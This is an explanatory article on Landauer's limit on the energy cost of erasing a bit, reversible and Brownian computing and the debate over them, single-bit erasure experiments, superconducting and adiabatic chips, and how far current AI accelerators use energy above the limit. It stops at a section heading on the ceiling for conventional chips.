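# Landauer's principle, reversible computing and the energy cost of superhuman minds

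## The theory: why erasing a bit costs energy, and how a computer can avoid erasing

Landauer's principle states that a computer must release at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit of information it erases, where T is the absolute temperature of its surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Rolf Landauer of IBM derived the limit in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961). Charles Bennett then proved in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973) that a computer can carry out any calculation without erasing its intermediate results, which is the basis of reversible computing. Both papers bear on whether a step of computation or thought requires a minimum amount of energy. This matters for chips and brains, and for estimates of how much thinking a mind far larger than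 a human one could do with a given amount of power.

A bit has one of two values, 0 or 1. A heat bath is a body, such as the air in a room, so large that it can absorb a machine's heat without getting noticeably warmer. The typical energy of random thermal motion at temperature T is kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin (27 °C), kT is about 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are open to a system. If there are W equally likely arrangements, the entropy is k ln W. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a system and its surroundings does not fall. A bath that absorbs heat Q at temperature T gains entropy Q/T, so a machine can lower its entropy only if it releases enough heat to make up for the drop.

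Earlier physicists had misidentified which operations must dissipate energy. *The Thermodynamics of Computation* (Bennett, 1982) quotes a 1949 lecture in which the mathematician John von Neumann assigned a loss of kT ln 2 to every elementary act of information, even transmitting a bit. The idea is natural, because a signal needs energy, and one much weaker than kT would be lost in thermal noise. But a signal can carry energy without losing it, and Landauer pointed out that the noise argument leaves open whether the machine has to turn that energy into heat.

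### Why erasure costs kT ln 2

Landauer modeled a bit as a particle in a landscape with two valleys and a hill between them. The particle represents 0 in the left valley and 1 in the right. The command RESTORE TO ONE must leave the particle in the right valley, wherever it started.

An operator who knows the starting position can do this without any net use of energy. If the particle is already on the right, the operator does nothing. If it is on the left, the operator pushes it over the hill and recovers the energy of the climb by braking it on the way down. But the operator has to choose between these routines based on the data, whereas a computer applies the same voltages whatever the data are.

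Without friction, no single routine can serve both cases. Suppose a force that varies over time in a fixed way could bring the particle to rest on the right from either valley. Without friction, the reverse of each motion would also obey the laws of mechanics. The particle would then start from rest in the right valley and, under an identical force each time, end sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Classical mechanics allows only one outcome from one starting condition, so no such force exists. With friction the task is easy: a force pushes the particle hard to the right, the particle settles, and the force is slowly removed. This works because friction lets two different histories end in the same state, but it also produces heat.

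The amount of heat follows from counting states. Take a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Before the reset the particle has two valleys open to it, and afterwards it has one. W halves, so the entropy of the bit falls by k ln 2, or 0.693 k. The bath must gain at least that much entropy, and it can do so only by absorbing kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin:

1.381 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules

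This minimum energy is called the Landauer limit. Landauer added that he had not shown that any device could reach it, though experimenters have since worked with single bits at energies close to the limit.

The same count works for any operation that merges states. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Two random input bits carry 2 bits of information. The output is 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 3/4, so it carries ¼ log₂ 4 + ¾ log₂ (4/3) = 0.811 bits. The gate has thrown away 1.189 bits, and it must release at least 1.189 × 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ = 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Landauer's own worked example, a three-bit device with an AND inside it, loses the same amount. (The 1961 paper prints the loss as 1.18 k, but that is the figure in bits. In units of k it is 0.82.)

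The heat released by erasing a bit can sometimes be recovered. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a single particle in a cylinder, where the top half stands for 1 and the bottom half for 0. A piston that slowly squeezes the particle into the bottom half erases the bit and sends kT ln 2 of heat into the bath. If the piston then slowly retreats, the particle absorbs the heat again and returns the work. So an operation can be logically irreversible, meaning that its output doesn't determine its input, and still be thermodynamically reversible, meaning that it creates no entropy overall.

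In a working computer, though, erasing a bit usually does waste energy, because the bits a program overwrites are not random but determined by its inputs. Bennett's *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011, first appeared in 2003) compares erasing such a bit to letting a gas expand into a vacuum and then squeezing it back. The erasing routine first removes the barrier, so the particle spreads over both valleys without doing any work, and then compresses the particle into one valley, which takes kT ln 2 of work. Condon and colleagues make a related point with two people, Alice and Bob, who each hold a copy of the same random bit. If Alice cannot communicate with Bob, she must release a full kT ln 2 of heat to clear her copy, even though the pair together have lost no information. Similarly, the information that would let a gate in a chip clear a bit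 without releasing this heat may exist elsewhere in the machine, but the gate has no access to it.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's 1961 paper describes a reversible gate with three bits, p, q and r. The gate leaves p and q unchanged, and flips r if p and q are both 1. Applying the gate twice restores the original bits, so it loses no information. If r starts at 0, it ends up holding p AND q. Computer scientists now call this the Toffoli gate, after Tommaso Toffoli, who developed reversible circuits with Edward Fredkin around 1980.

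Landauer nonetheless concluded that a machine made of such gates would not be useful. Every AND needs a fresh 0 to write on and leaves extra bits behind, so a long program fills the memory with leftovers. Preparing the fresh 0s also requires setting a long row of bits to 0, which is erasure. The machine would therefore avoid producing heat while running a program, but would produce a comparable amount while loading it.

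But the leftovers are not random, and Bennett found a way to use that. First the machine runs the program and writes a history of every step on blank memory, so that each state has only one possible predecessor. Then it copies the answer onto another blank stretch of memory, which loses no information. Finally it runs the program backwards. Each backward step removes one entry from the history, until the history is blank again and the working memory holds the original input. The copy of the answer remains because the backward run doesn't change it.

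The circuit below illustrates the method with three Toffoli gates. It computes whether three input bits a, b and c are all 1, using a scratch bit w and an output bit z that both start at 0. The table follows the case where all three inputs are 1.

| Step | a | b | c | w | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip w if a and b are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flip z if w and c are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
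| Flip w if a and b are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last gate repeats the first, which undoes it and returns w to 0 for every choice of a, b and c. This works because a and b are still there and together determine what w contains. The middle gate writes the answer directly onto a blank bit, so this circuit needs no separate copying step. Two ordinary AND gates would compute the same answer with one gate fewer, but if they discarded their inputs, they would lose 2.46 bits on random data and release at least 7.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

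Bennett calculated how much time and memory a general program needs to run reversibly on a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape of squares. If the ordinary machine takes n steps, uses s squares and produces an output of length l, the reversible one takes 4n + 4l + 5 steps, and its history fills n + 1 squares. The extra time is tolerable, but the memory can be a serious problem. A job with a million steps and 100 squares of working tape needs about a million squares of history. Cutting the job into segments and cleaning up after each one reduces the temporary storage to about 2√(ns), or 20,000 squares in this case, but doubles the time again.

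Bennett improved on this in 1989 with a nested version of the method. Its memory grows only as s log n, and its time as n^(1+δ), where δ can be any number above zero. Frank and Ammer (2017), in *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes*, conjecture that no general method achieves a lower product of time and memory. *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation*, by Buhrman, Tromp and Vitányi (2001), gives a range of methods between Bennett's and one that saves memory but takes exponential time. According to Condon and colleagues, it is still unknown whether every program has a reversible version that needs only a constant factor more time and memory. Many particular programs do much better than the general bounds. Bennett mentions that differential equations can often be solved numerically by reversible algorithms with no penalty.

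Bennett's procedure still leaves the input in memory. If a program can compute the input from the output, a longer version of the procedure can remove the input too. Otherwise the user must store it or eventually erase it, which uses at least the energy set by Landauer's limit. Condon and colleagues stress that this energy is needed again for every new job. But the amount depends on the length of the input, not the number of steps, so it is tiny for a long calculation on a short input.

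### Ballistic and Brownian computers

Reversible logic removes Landauer's reason why a computer must dissipate energy, but it doesn't show that a physical machine could avoid doing so. Much of Bennett's 1982 review discusses idealised machines that might.

Fredkin and Toffoli's ballistic computer is made of billiard balls. A row of balls crosses a starting line at exactly the same speed, with a ball for each 1 in the input and a gap for each 0. The balls bounce off fixed mirrors and off one another, and the pattern in which they cross the finish line is the output. With perfectly elastic collisions, the machine computes at full speed and dissipates nothing. But small errors roughly double at each collision between balls, so an initial error of one part in 10¹⁵ would make the paths unpredictable after a few dozen collisions. Bennett calculated that even fluctuating tidal forces from turbulence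 in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the motion within a few hundred collisions. Correcting the paths every few collisions would keep the machine working, but correction dissipates energy.

A Brownian computer uses random thermal motion to move its parts, which interlock so that they can move only forwards or backwards along the path of the computation. RNA polymerase is close to a natural example. This enzyme copies a gene from DNA into RNA one letter at a time, and sometimes steps back and removes a letter. Bennett designed a hypothetical Turing machine of loose, frictionless clockwork that works the same way.

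Without a driving force, such a machine drifts at random and takes about n² moves to get through n steps. If each forward step releases an energy ε, forward moves outnumber backward ones by a factor of e^(ε/kT), so even a small ε produces steady net progress. In Bennett's example, the enzyme's raw materials are 10% more concentrated than they would be at equilibrium. The enzyme then takes 11 steps forward for every 10 back and dissipates kT ln (11/10), or about 0.1 kT, per net step. That is about a seventh of the Landauer limit, although living cells drive the enzyme much harder.

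For small ε, the surplus of forward over backward moves is proportional to ε, and so is the speed. The heat per step therefore falls in proportion to the speed, so a machine running half as fast releases half as much heat per step. A machine running at any nonzero speed releases some heat, but slowing it down can make the heat per step as small as desired. Adiabatic circuits, which change their voltages gradually, follow a similar rule. Frank and Ammer conclude that cutting their energy per operation by a factor F means slowing the devices by at least F, so a designer who wants the same output needs at least F times as many of them.

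The rule breaks down if the program is logically irreversible. A Brownian machine running such a program can step back into states that lead to the present one but were never part of the computation. In an ordinary program, these states can outnumber the ones the computation actually passed through by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and a weakly driven machine would wander among them. To keep the computation moving forward, the driving energy must exceed roughly kT ln m per step, where m is the average number of possible predecessors of a state. An ordinary computer discards about one bit per operation, which makes m about 2, so Bennett reached Landauer's kT ln 2 by a different argument.

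### The dispute over Brownian computers

John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, rejects much of this. In *Brownian Computation Is Thermodynamically Irreversible* (2013), he calls Landauer's principle "at best a poorly supported speculation". The main disagreement is over whether ignorance counts as entropy. The standard derivation gives a bit of unknown value k ln 2 more entropy than a bit of known value. Norton replies that whether physical forces balance does not depend on what anyone knows about the bit.

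Ladyman and Robertson (2013), in *Landauer Defended*, defend a proof based on the second law. If a device could erase for less than the limit, someone could build it into a cycle that violates that law. Bennett argued similarly in 2003 against an earlier paper by Norton and John Earman. They had described an engine that extracts work from a single molecule by running one of two subroutines, depending on which side of a partition the molecule is on. Neither subroutine appears to erase anything. Bennett answered that both subroutines end by jumping back to the same first instruction. That jump is an erasure because it merges two states into one, and the engine gives back the work at that step. He also conceded that the principle is in a sense only a restatement of the second law. It is therefore only as secure as the second law is for systems of a few molecules.

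Norton has a separate objection to Brownian computers, which holds even if their logic is perfectly reversible. The machine starts in one known state and, once released, wanders over all n stages of its computation, just as a gas of one molecule spreads through a chamber when someone removes a partition. Such free expansion is irreversible, and an n-fold expansion creates k ln n of entropy. Trapping the machine in its final state with 99% probability creates about 4.6 k more. In Norton's view, Bennett missed this because he tracked energy, which hardly changes, instead of entropy. Running the machine slowly doesn't make the process reversible, just as gas leaking into a vacuum through a pinhole expands irreversibly however slow the leak is.

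Bennett's 2003 paper doesn't answer this, because it was published ten years earlier. Later calculations mostly support Norton on the entropy and Bennett on what it means for computing. Strasberg, Cerrillo and colleagues (2015), in *Thermodynamics of stochastic Turing machines*, modelled a reversible Turing machine that hops at random along its path. The rate at which it creates entropy can be made arbitrarily close to zero, as Bennett held. The total still grows as the logarithm of the number of steps, as Norton held, so the entropy created per step approaches zero in a long computation. Utsumi, Golubev and Peper (2023), in *Thermodynamic cost of Brownian computers in the stochastic thermodynamics of resetting*, asked whether stopping the machine the moment it first reaches the answer would avoid this entropy increase. They found that resetting the machine for the next run still takes work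 that grows as the logarithm of the number of states. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, agrees with Norton on the minimum of k ln n, but reports that this minimum matters less in Brownian circuits that pass tokens around a network. Condon and colleagues mention a 2024 design for a device that never needs resetting and so avoids the work of a reset.

Norton's term, k ln n, is small compared with the other sources of heat. For a computation of a million steps, it is 13.8 k, so resetting the machine releases 13.8 kT of heat. Erasing one bit at each step would release at least 693,000 kT, about 50,000 times as much. A useful machine also needs a driving force to run at a practical speed. At 0.1 kT per step, driving the machine dissipates 100,000 kT over the million steps, about 7,000 times Norton's term.

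In *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation*, Norton makes a broader claim that would be more damaging if right. He argues that thermal fluctuations prevent thermodynamically reversible processes from ever completing at molecular scale, and that a machine must create more than k ln 2 of entropy to have a reasonable chance of finishing a step. He grants that a Brownian computer need not create this much entropy at every step, because its whole computation is a single long process. A machine that must complete each step before beginning the next does have to, so on his account the number of such steps determines the minimum entropy it creates, whether or not its logic is reversible. Bennett, however, counts machines that an outside force moves slowly from step to step among those whose dissipation can approach zero. The calculations by Strasberg, Utsumi and their colleagues do not settle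 this disagreement, because they concern machines that are free to wander from start to finish.

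## Laboratory tests: erasing single bits and building reversible circuits

For half a century nobody tested Landauer's limit directly, because 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules is far too little heat for a thermometer to register. Physicists eventually made a bit out of an object they could film and calculated the heat from its movements. Engineers have also built circuits that avoid erasing bits, including a superconducting ring that moves a bit one place using less energy than the limit.

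### Erasing a bit with a laser and a bead

Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, built Landauer's two valleys with a focused laser beam, which attracts a small glass bead. They put a silica bead 2 micrometres across in water and switched the beam between two points 10,000 times a second. This was too fast for the bead to follow, so the beam acted on it like two wells with a barrier between them. The left well stood for 0 and the right well for 1. At a laser power of 48 milliwatts, the barrier was more than 8 kT high, and random thermal motion would carry the bead over it only about once in 3,000 seconds. At 15 milliwatts, the barrier was 2.2 kT high, and the bead could cross it about every ten seconds.

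To erase the bit, the team first lowered the barrier over one second. A motor then moved the water cell past the laser at a steadily increasing speed for a time τ, so that the drag of the water pushed the bead to the right. The team then stopped the motor and raised the barrier over another second. This procedure was an erasure because it was the same wherever the bead started.

A camera recorded the bead's position 502 times a second, to within 10 nanometres. For each short interval, the team multiplied the force on the bead by the distance it moved and added up the results over the cycle. The bead ended in a well as deep as the one it started in, so the work done on it must, on average, have become heat in the water. The team ran separate series for beads starting on the left and on the right, and typically averaged over more than 600 cycles. The test was valid even though they knew where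 each bead started, because the routine didn't depend on this knowledge.

The average heat released fell towards kT ln 2 as τ increased to 40 seconds. Some individual cycles released less than this limit, and a few absorbed heat, because thermal motion happened to carry the bead in the right direction. The averages stayed at or above the limit.

At best, about 95% of the cycles left the bead in the intended well, since it could hop back while the barrier was rising. Unreliable erasure has a lower minimum. If a fraction r of the attempts succeed, the minimum is kT [ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln (1 − r)]. This is 0.49 kT at 95%, and zero at 50%, where the routine has done nothing to the bit. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, therefore averaged only the cycles that ended in the correct well, which approximates a fully reliable erasure. Their results fit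 the formula

heat = kT ln 2 + B/τ, with B = 8.15 kT seconds

When they let the fit choose the first term as well, it came out at 0.72 kT, against a predicted 0.693 kT. Each measurement had an uncertainty of about 0.15 kT, so the agreement is good but not very precise. The method also omits any heat released by raising and lowering the barrier. The 2015 paper estimates this and other omitted heat by simulation, and describes it as 10% of the limit. (It prints the figure as 0.7 kT, which would be the whole limit. Ten percent is 0.07 kT.)

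The B/τ term is the extra heat released by erasing quickly. Drag is proportional to speed, so moving the bead the same distance in half the time takes twice the force and releases twice the extra heat. A 40-second push releases about 0.90 kT in total, and a 10-second push about 1.51 kT, more than twice the limit. Getting within 1% of the limit would take about 20 minutes. B depends on the device. A 2-micrometre bead in water is large and heavily damped, and a smaller bit with less friction can change state much faster for the same heat.

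Later experiments tested the limit more precisely and in other systems. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014), replaced the light wells with a "virtual" landscape. Their apparatus repeatedly measured a particle's position and applied the electric force that a chosen landscape would have exerted. The experimenters therefore knew the landscape's shape at every moment, including while the barrier moved. They confirmed Landauer's limit. In a control run, the work required for similar manipulations that didn't reduce the number of states approached zero as they were done more slowly.

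A similar trap with two unequal wells produced an apparent exception. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* reports that erasing such a bit can take less than kT ln 2. The heat depends on the number of microscopic arrangements, and a particle has more possible positions in a wide well than in a narrow one. Moving it into the wide well therefore halves the number of logical states without halving the number of microscopic arrangements.

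Hong and colleagues (2016) reset nanomagnets, which are much more like the bits in a hard disk, and measured an energy loss consistent with the limit. Michael Frank, a longtime advocate of reversible computing, reviews several of these tests in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019). One of them examined the other half of Landauer's claim, that operations which erase nothing have no such minimum loss. The experimenters moved charge slowly across a resistor without erasing known information, and the process dissipated much less than kT ln 2.

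### A superconducting bit, and the cost of keeping it cold

A superconductor carries current without resistance. A magnetic field can pass through a thin superconducting film in narrow threads, each surrounded by a circulating current called a vortex. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) cooled a niobium film to 4.2 kelvin and looked for places where flaws in the metal gave a vortex two neighbouring resting positions, which could stand for 0 and 1. At this temperature the Landauer limit is 4.0 × 10⁻²³ joules, 71 times lower than at 300 kelvin.

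An alternating current pushed the vortex back and forth, while a magnetic sensor on a fine tip tracked it to within about 0.3 nanometres. When the vortex has to jump a barrier, its motion lags behind the driving force. The team calculated the work per cycle from the force and this lag. The lowest value for a strongly driven vortex was about four times the limit.

That experiment measured moving a bit back and forth, not erasing it. Each cycle moved the vortex over the barrier and back, always from a known position. Erasing a random bit takes one jump, or none if the bit already has the right value, which happens half the time. On average, an erasure should therefore need about a quarter of the work of a full cycle at the same speed. The measuring method relies on a steady oscillation, so the team could not measure a single erasure and simulated it instead.

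| Operation | Energy, as a multiple of the limit at 4.2 K | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One full driven cycle, lowest value | 4 | Measured |
| One erasure at 150 kHz | about 5 | Simulated |
| Operation at 250 MHz | about 10 | Estimated |

The lowest measured value also came from a poor memory. Its vortex hopped between the two positions on its own about 7,000 times a second, so it would lose a stored bit in a fraction of a millisecond. According to simulations, another pair of positions would keep a bit for about 12 days, but driving the vortex between them took more work. In the first pair, slow driving took even less work than the Landauer limit. This doesn't contradict Landauer's principle, because the vortex had time in each cycle to spread over both positions and reabsorb the heat it had released, much as a particle does when a piston retreats.

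Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, notes that the cost of refrigeration considerably reduces the vortex bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. The second law sets the minimum cost. A refrigerator that removes heat Q at a low temperature T₁ and releases it at a higher temperature T₂ must release at least Q × T₂/T₁, or the total entropy would fall. For one bit erased exactly at the limit, the heat released into a room at 300 kelvin is at least

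4.02 × 10⁻²³ × 300/4.2 = 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules

This equals the minimum energy needed to erase the bit at room temperature. The low temperature cancels out, since kT₁ ln 2 × T₂/T₁ = kT₂ ln 2. A vortex bit that erases at five times the limit would use at least 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules with an ideal refrigerator, and real refrigerators need more. If the million-fold figure leaves out cooling, counting the energy used by even an ideal refrigerator would reduce it to about 14,000. Superconducting hardware can still save energy if it gets closer to the limit than warm hardware does.

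### Moving bits without erasing them

A shift register is a row of cells that passes bits from one cell to the next. Shifting bits is a basic operation in any computer, and it erases nothing, so the Landauer limit doesn't apply to it. Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov (2025), in *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit*, tested whether a real circuit could shift bits while dissipating less energy than the limit.

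Their first circuit was a ring of 256 Josephson junctions, each a thin barrier between two superconductors. Magnetic vortices, each representing a bit, travelled around the ring, pushed by a steady current against a slight drag. The energy lost when a vortex passes one junction is the current per junction times the magnetic flux quantum, a constant of nature equal to 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ webers. To stay below the limit at 4.2 kelvin, the circuit had to run on less than about 20 billionths of an ampere per junction, or 5 millionths for the whole ring.

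It did so as long as a vortex took more than about 0.7 nanoseconds to go around the ring, or 1.4 billion circuits a second. At that threshold the vortices were travelling at about 70% of their top speed, so the low dissipation did not depend on running very slowly. But this dissipation is for a single shift from one junction to the next. A bit that goes all the way around makes 256 shifts, so at the threshold speed it dissipates 256 times the limit.

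The second circuit, a ring that combined ordinary sections with sections made of nSQUIDs, missed the target. Its best result was about 16 times the limit per shift. nSQUIDs are superconducting loops whose two-well landscape a circuit can reshape gradually, and engineers have proposed them as building blocks for reversible logic. Tolpygo and colleagues attribute the loss to uneven movement and to energy barriers they had not anticipated where the ordinary and nSQUID sections meet. Neither the first circuit nor the second performed any logic.

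### Recycling energy in ordinary transistors

Conventional chips represent a bit as a voltage on a wire. The wire and the transistors connected to it store charge, so they act as a capacitor. When a switch suddenly connects this capacitor, with capacitance C, to a supply at voltage V, the supply delivers a charge CV, which takes CV² of energy. Half of this energy is stored in the capacitor. The other ½CV² turns to heat in the resistance of the switch, however large or small that resistance is. When the chip later connects the wire to ground, the stored half becomes heat too.

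Adiabatic charging avoids most of this loss by raising the supply voltage gradually over a time τ. The current is then about CV/τ. A current I in a resistance R produces heat at a rate I²R, so the total over the ramp is

(CV/τ)² × R × τ = (RC/τ) CV²

This approximation holds when τ is much longer than RC, the time the circuit naturally takes to charge. A ramp lasting 20 RC loses a tenth as much energy as sudden switching, and a ramp lasting 200 RC loses a hundredth. Transistors also leak current, so beyond some point slowing the ramp further wastes more energy than it saves.

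To recover the stored energy, the circuit must run the ramp in reverse, starting from the voltage already on the wire. The right ramp depends on whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1, and reversible logic keeps that information. A circuit that has discarded it has to switch the wire suddenly. Erasing a bit in an ordinary chip therefore wastes the energy of the whole signal, which is far more than kT ln 2.

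Vaire Computing, a London startup, built a test chip, Ice River, to combine reversible logic with gradual charging. It uses a 22-nanometre version of CMOS, the standard transistor technology. A resonator on the chip moves energy back and forth between the power supply and the logic, somewhat like a pendulum. Michael Frank, who now works at Vaire, told Science News that earlier physical chips had not combined reversible logic with this kind of power supply on the chip (*This experimental computer chip reuses energy*).

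The chip ran at 500 MHz. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives its "energy-recovery factors" as 1.77 for a plain array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. Each factor is the energy lost under a conventional driver, which switches the voltage abruptly, divided by the energy lost under the resonator. The resonator therefore reduced the loss by 44% for the capacitors and 29% for the adder. The adder's saving matches the figure of about 30% that Science News reported for a test in August 2025. Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, reported the two factors, so they are the company's own measurements.

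While Vaire was still waiting for its chip, Clarke's *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* reported that simulations had predicted an energy saving of a factor of 2. According to Kahn (2025), Vaire later said initial tests suggested that electricity use could be halved for many computations, but outside laboratories had not yet verified the result.

Ice River was far from a usable processor. Earley told Clarke that the team had focused on the resonator and kept the logic "relatively simple and unoptimized", with only shift registers and adders. A second chip was meant to focus on the logic and compete with conventional designs on power, performance and area. Vaire's website lists press coverage up to September 2026 but no measurements from a newer chip. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that the company is aiming for 1 GHz in its next production chip, twice Ice River's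 speed.

Vaire expects to make up for slow chips by using more of them. Earley told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy by a factor of four. That is true of energy per second, because by the formula above each operation uses half as much energy and the chip performs half as many operations per second. Two such chips would match the original's output on half its power. Quanta Magazine (2025) points to AI as a promising use, because AI calculations often run on many processors in parallel. But the buyer has to pay for twice as many chips, an objection that Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, also raised in Science News. He expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream.

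### From single bits to whole computers

Frank (2021), in *Reversible Computing*, calls reversible hardware "the only future for general digital computing", because the conventional approach is nearing hard thermodynamic limits. Frank's strongest argument concerns signal energy, ½CV². A conventional chip can lower this energy only by reducing capacitance or voltage, and signals that are too weak get lost in thermal noise. A reversible chip can keep its signals strong and reuse most of their energy.

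David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, is more doubtful about what logical reversibility achieves. His review *The Stochastic Thermodynamics of Computation* (2019) argues that a fair comparison with ordinary machines must include the work of clearing a reversible machine for its next job. For example, an AND gate with random inputs discards 1.189 bits. A Toffoli gate computing the same function discards nothing, but it leaves two input bits to clear. At the Landauer limit, clearing them takes as much energy as erasing 2 bits, or 1.189 bits if the clearing circuit can use the AND result. A single reversible gate therefore saves no energy at that limit.

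Frank's argument is stronger for long calculations. Bennett's method leaves only the input and the answer to erase, while a conventional machine might erase a bit at every step. Wolpert's point still holds in principle, since an ideal irreversible device that performed the entire calculation in one slow operation could do at least as well. But nobody knows how to build such a device for a large program, and engineers have to work with gates that each act on only a few bits. Whether the saving would outweigh the extra circuitry and the slower clock depends on chips that nobody has built yet.

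The single-bit experiments cannot settle this either, because they measure only the heat that the bit releases. In the bead experiment, a 15-milliwatt laser beam carried 0.6 joules during a 40-second push, about 2 × 10²⁰ times the Landauer limit, and the camera and motor used additional energy. Leaving out the equipment's energy use is reasonable in a test of Landauer's principle, but it means the experiment doesn't test Norton's broader claim that completing a step at molecular scale requires extra entropy, since the equipment that guided the bead produced far more entropy than he says is required.

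A computer would also need to be far more reliable. The bead ended in the wrong well in about one cycle in 20, while a processor performs billions of operations a second and can tolerate almost no errors. The computer would have to generate its own control signals for billions of bits at once, using circuits that waste very little energy. Ice River's resonator is an early attempt at this, but even when driving plain capacitors it lost more than half as much energy as a conventional driver.

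## Energy accounts: how far chips and brains sit above the Landauer limit

Commercial chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit, and brains almost certainly do too, but published estimates of the gap range from a factor of about 1 to more than a billion. Much of this spread arises because researchers count different things. The limit applies to the erasure of one bit, but nobody can count erasures directly in a working chip or brain. Researchers instead divide its energy use by something easier to count, such as transistor switches, arithmetic operations, or signals arriving at synapses (the junctions between nerve cells). One arithmetic operation takes thousands of switches, so the same chip looks thousands of times less efficient when measured per operation than per switch.

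The result also depends on which energy uses are counted. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) point out in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that a machine supplied with blank memory can record information while releasing almost no heat, so the total must include the energy used to blank that memory.

### Chips: energy per operation and per switch

AI accelerators are chips that mostly multiply and add numbers. Nvidia's R200 entered volume production in 2026. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, gives its peak rate as about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on 4-bit numbers, and its power as 1,800 to 2,300 watts. At 2,000 watts:

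2,000 / (5 × 10¹⁶) = 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation

This is about 14 million times the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin. It is a best case because the peak rate is for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips many multiplications by zero but Nvidia counts them as done. Sharma assumes 10¹² operations per joule for real workloads, to account for idle time, cooling and data movement. At that rate, each operation uses about 350 million times the limit.

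But an operation erases more than one bit. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy cites an estimate that current circuits erase about 8n² bits when they multiply two n-bit numbers, or 128 bits for 4-bit numbers. If every R200 operation were a 4-bit multiplication, the chip would use about 110,000 times the Landauer minimum for the bits it erases.

The energy per transistor switch gives a similar picture. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, supply the necessary figures for Nvidia's older H100. It draws 700 watts and has 80 billion transistors, of which perhaps 10% switch in each cycle, and it runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second:

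700 / (8 × 10¹⁰ × 0.1 × 1.83 × 10⁹) = 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per switch

Switching one transistor uses about 17,000 times the Landauer limit. An H100 operation on 16-bit numbers uses about 250 million times the limit, because the chip makes about 15,000 switches for every operation it completes. Few of these switches do arithmetic. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors, while the H100 has 148,000 for each operation it performs per cycle. The remaining transistors handle control, storage and other number formats.

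A switch in a conventional chip erases roughly one bit, so the per-switch figure better shows how far the hardware is from Landauer's limit. In 2020 Carlsmith estimated that chips used 10⁵ to 10⁶ times the limit per erased bit, and reported that engineers expected progress to level off between 10³ and 10⁵ times the limit. By this rough calculation, the H100 is already in the range where they expected progress to level off.

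### Where the energy goes

Chips need some of this extra energy to be reliable. Thermal motion carries a bit over an energy barrier of height E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT) per attempt. The H100 makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second. If each switch counts as one attempt, keeping errors below one a year takes a barrier of about 61 kT, or 90 times the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues similarly suggest that a reliable switch needs 10 to 100 times the minimum. Adiabatic charging could recover much of this energy, but a conventional chip turns it into heat.

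Wires account for much of the rest. A transistor has to charge the wire that leads to the next transistor, and shrinking a chip barely changes the capacitance of a given length of wire. It stayed at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre from 2007 to 2022. Neighbouring transistors on the H100 are about 100 nanometres apart. Charging and discharging a wire of just that length at 0.7 volts takes

2 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁷ × 0.7² = 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules

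or 3,400 times the limit. Many wires are much longer.

Lowering the voltage would help, because the energy is proportional to its square. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts. But at that voltage it would pass only about four times as much current when on as when off, and the circuitry needed to correct the resulting errors would probably cancel the savings. Ho and colleagues take 0.1 volts as the lowest practical value, which would cut the energy in the wires by a factor of 49.

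Fetching data from memory uses far more energy than arithmetic. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026), a 32-bit operation on a chip made with a 7-nanometre process takes 1.31 picojoules (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules), while reading 64 bits from ordinary off-chip memory takes about 1,300 picojoules. The move from 45-nanometre to 7-nanometre processes cut the energy of the operation by almost two thirds but did not change the energy of the memory access.

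The high-bandwidth memory in AI accelerators uses less energy, at 250 to 450 picojoules per 64 bits. That is still about 2 billion times the Landauer limit per bit, although moving a bit has no such minimum. At 5 picojoules a bit, fetching one 4-bit number uses as much energy as 500 of the R200's operations. Accelerators are therefore designed to use each number many times before fetching another.

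Lee and Bruck propose doing the arithmetic inside the memory. UPMEM, which makes chips that do this, reported that they were 20 times as efficient as conventional servers. But a later evaluation that Lee and Bruck cite found that the chips used only 11–20% less energy on some database tasks and 58% more on others.

### The ceiling for conventional chips

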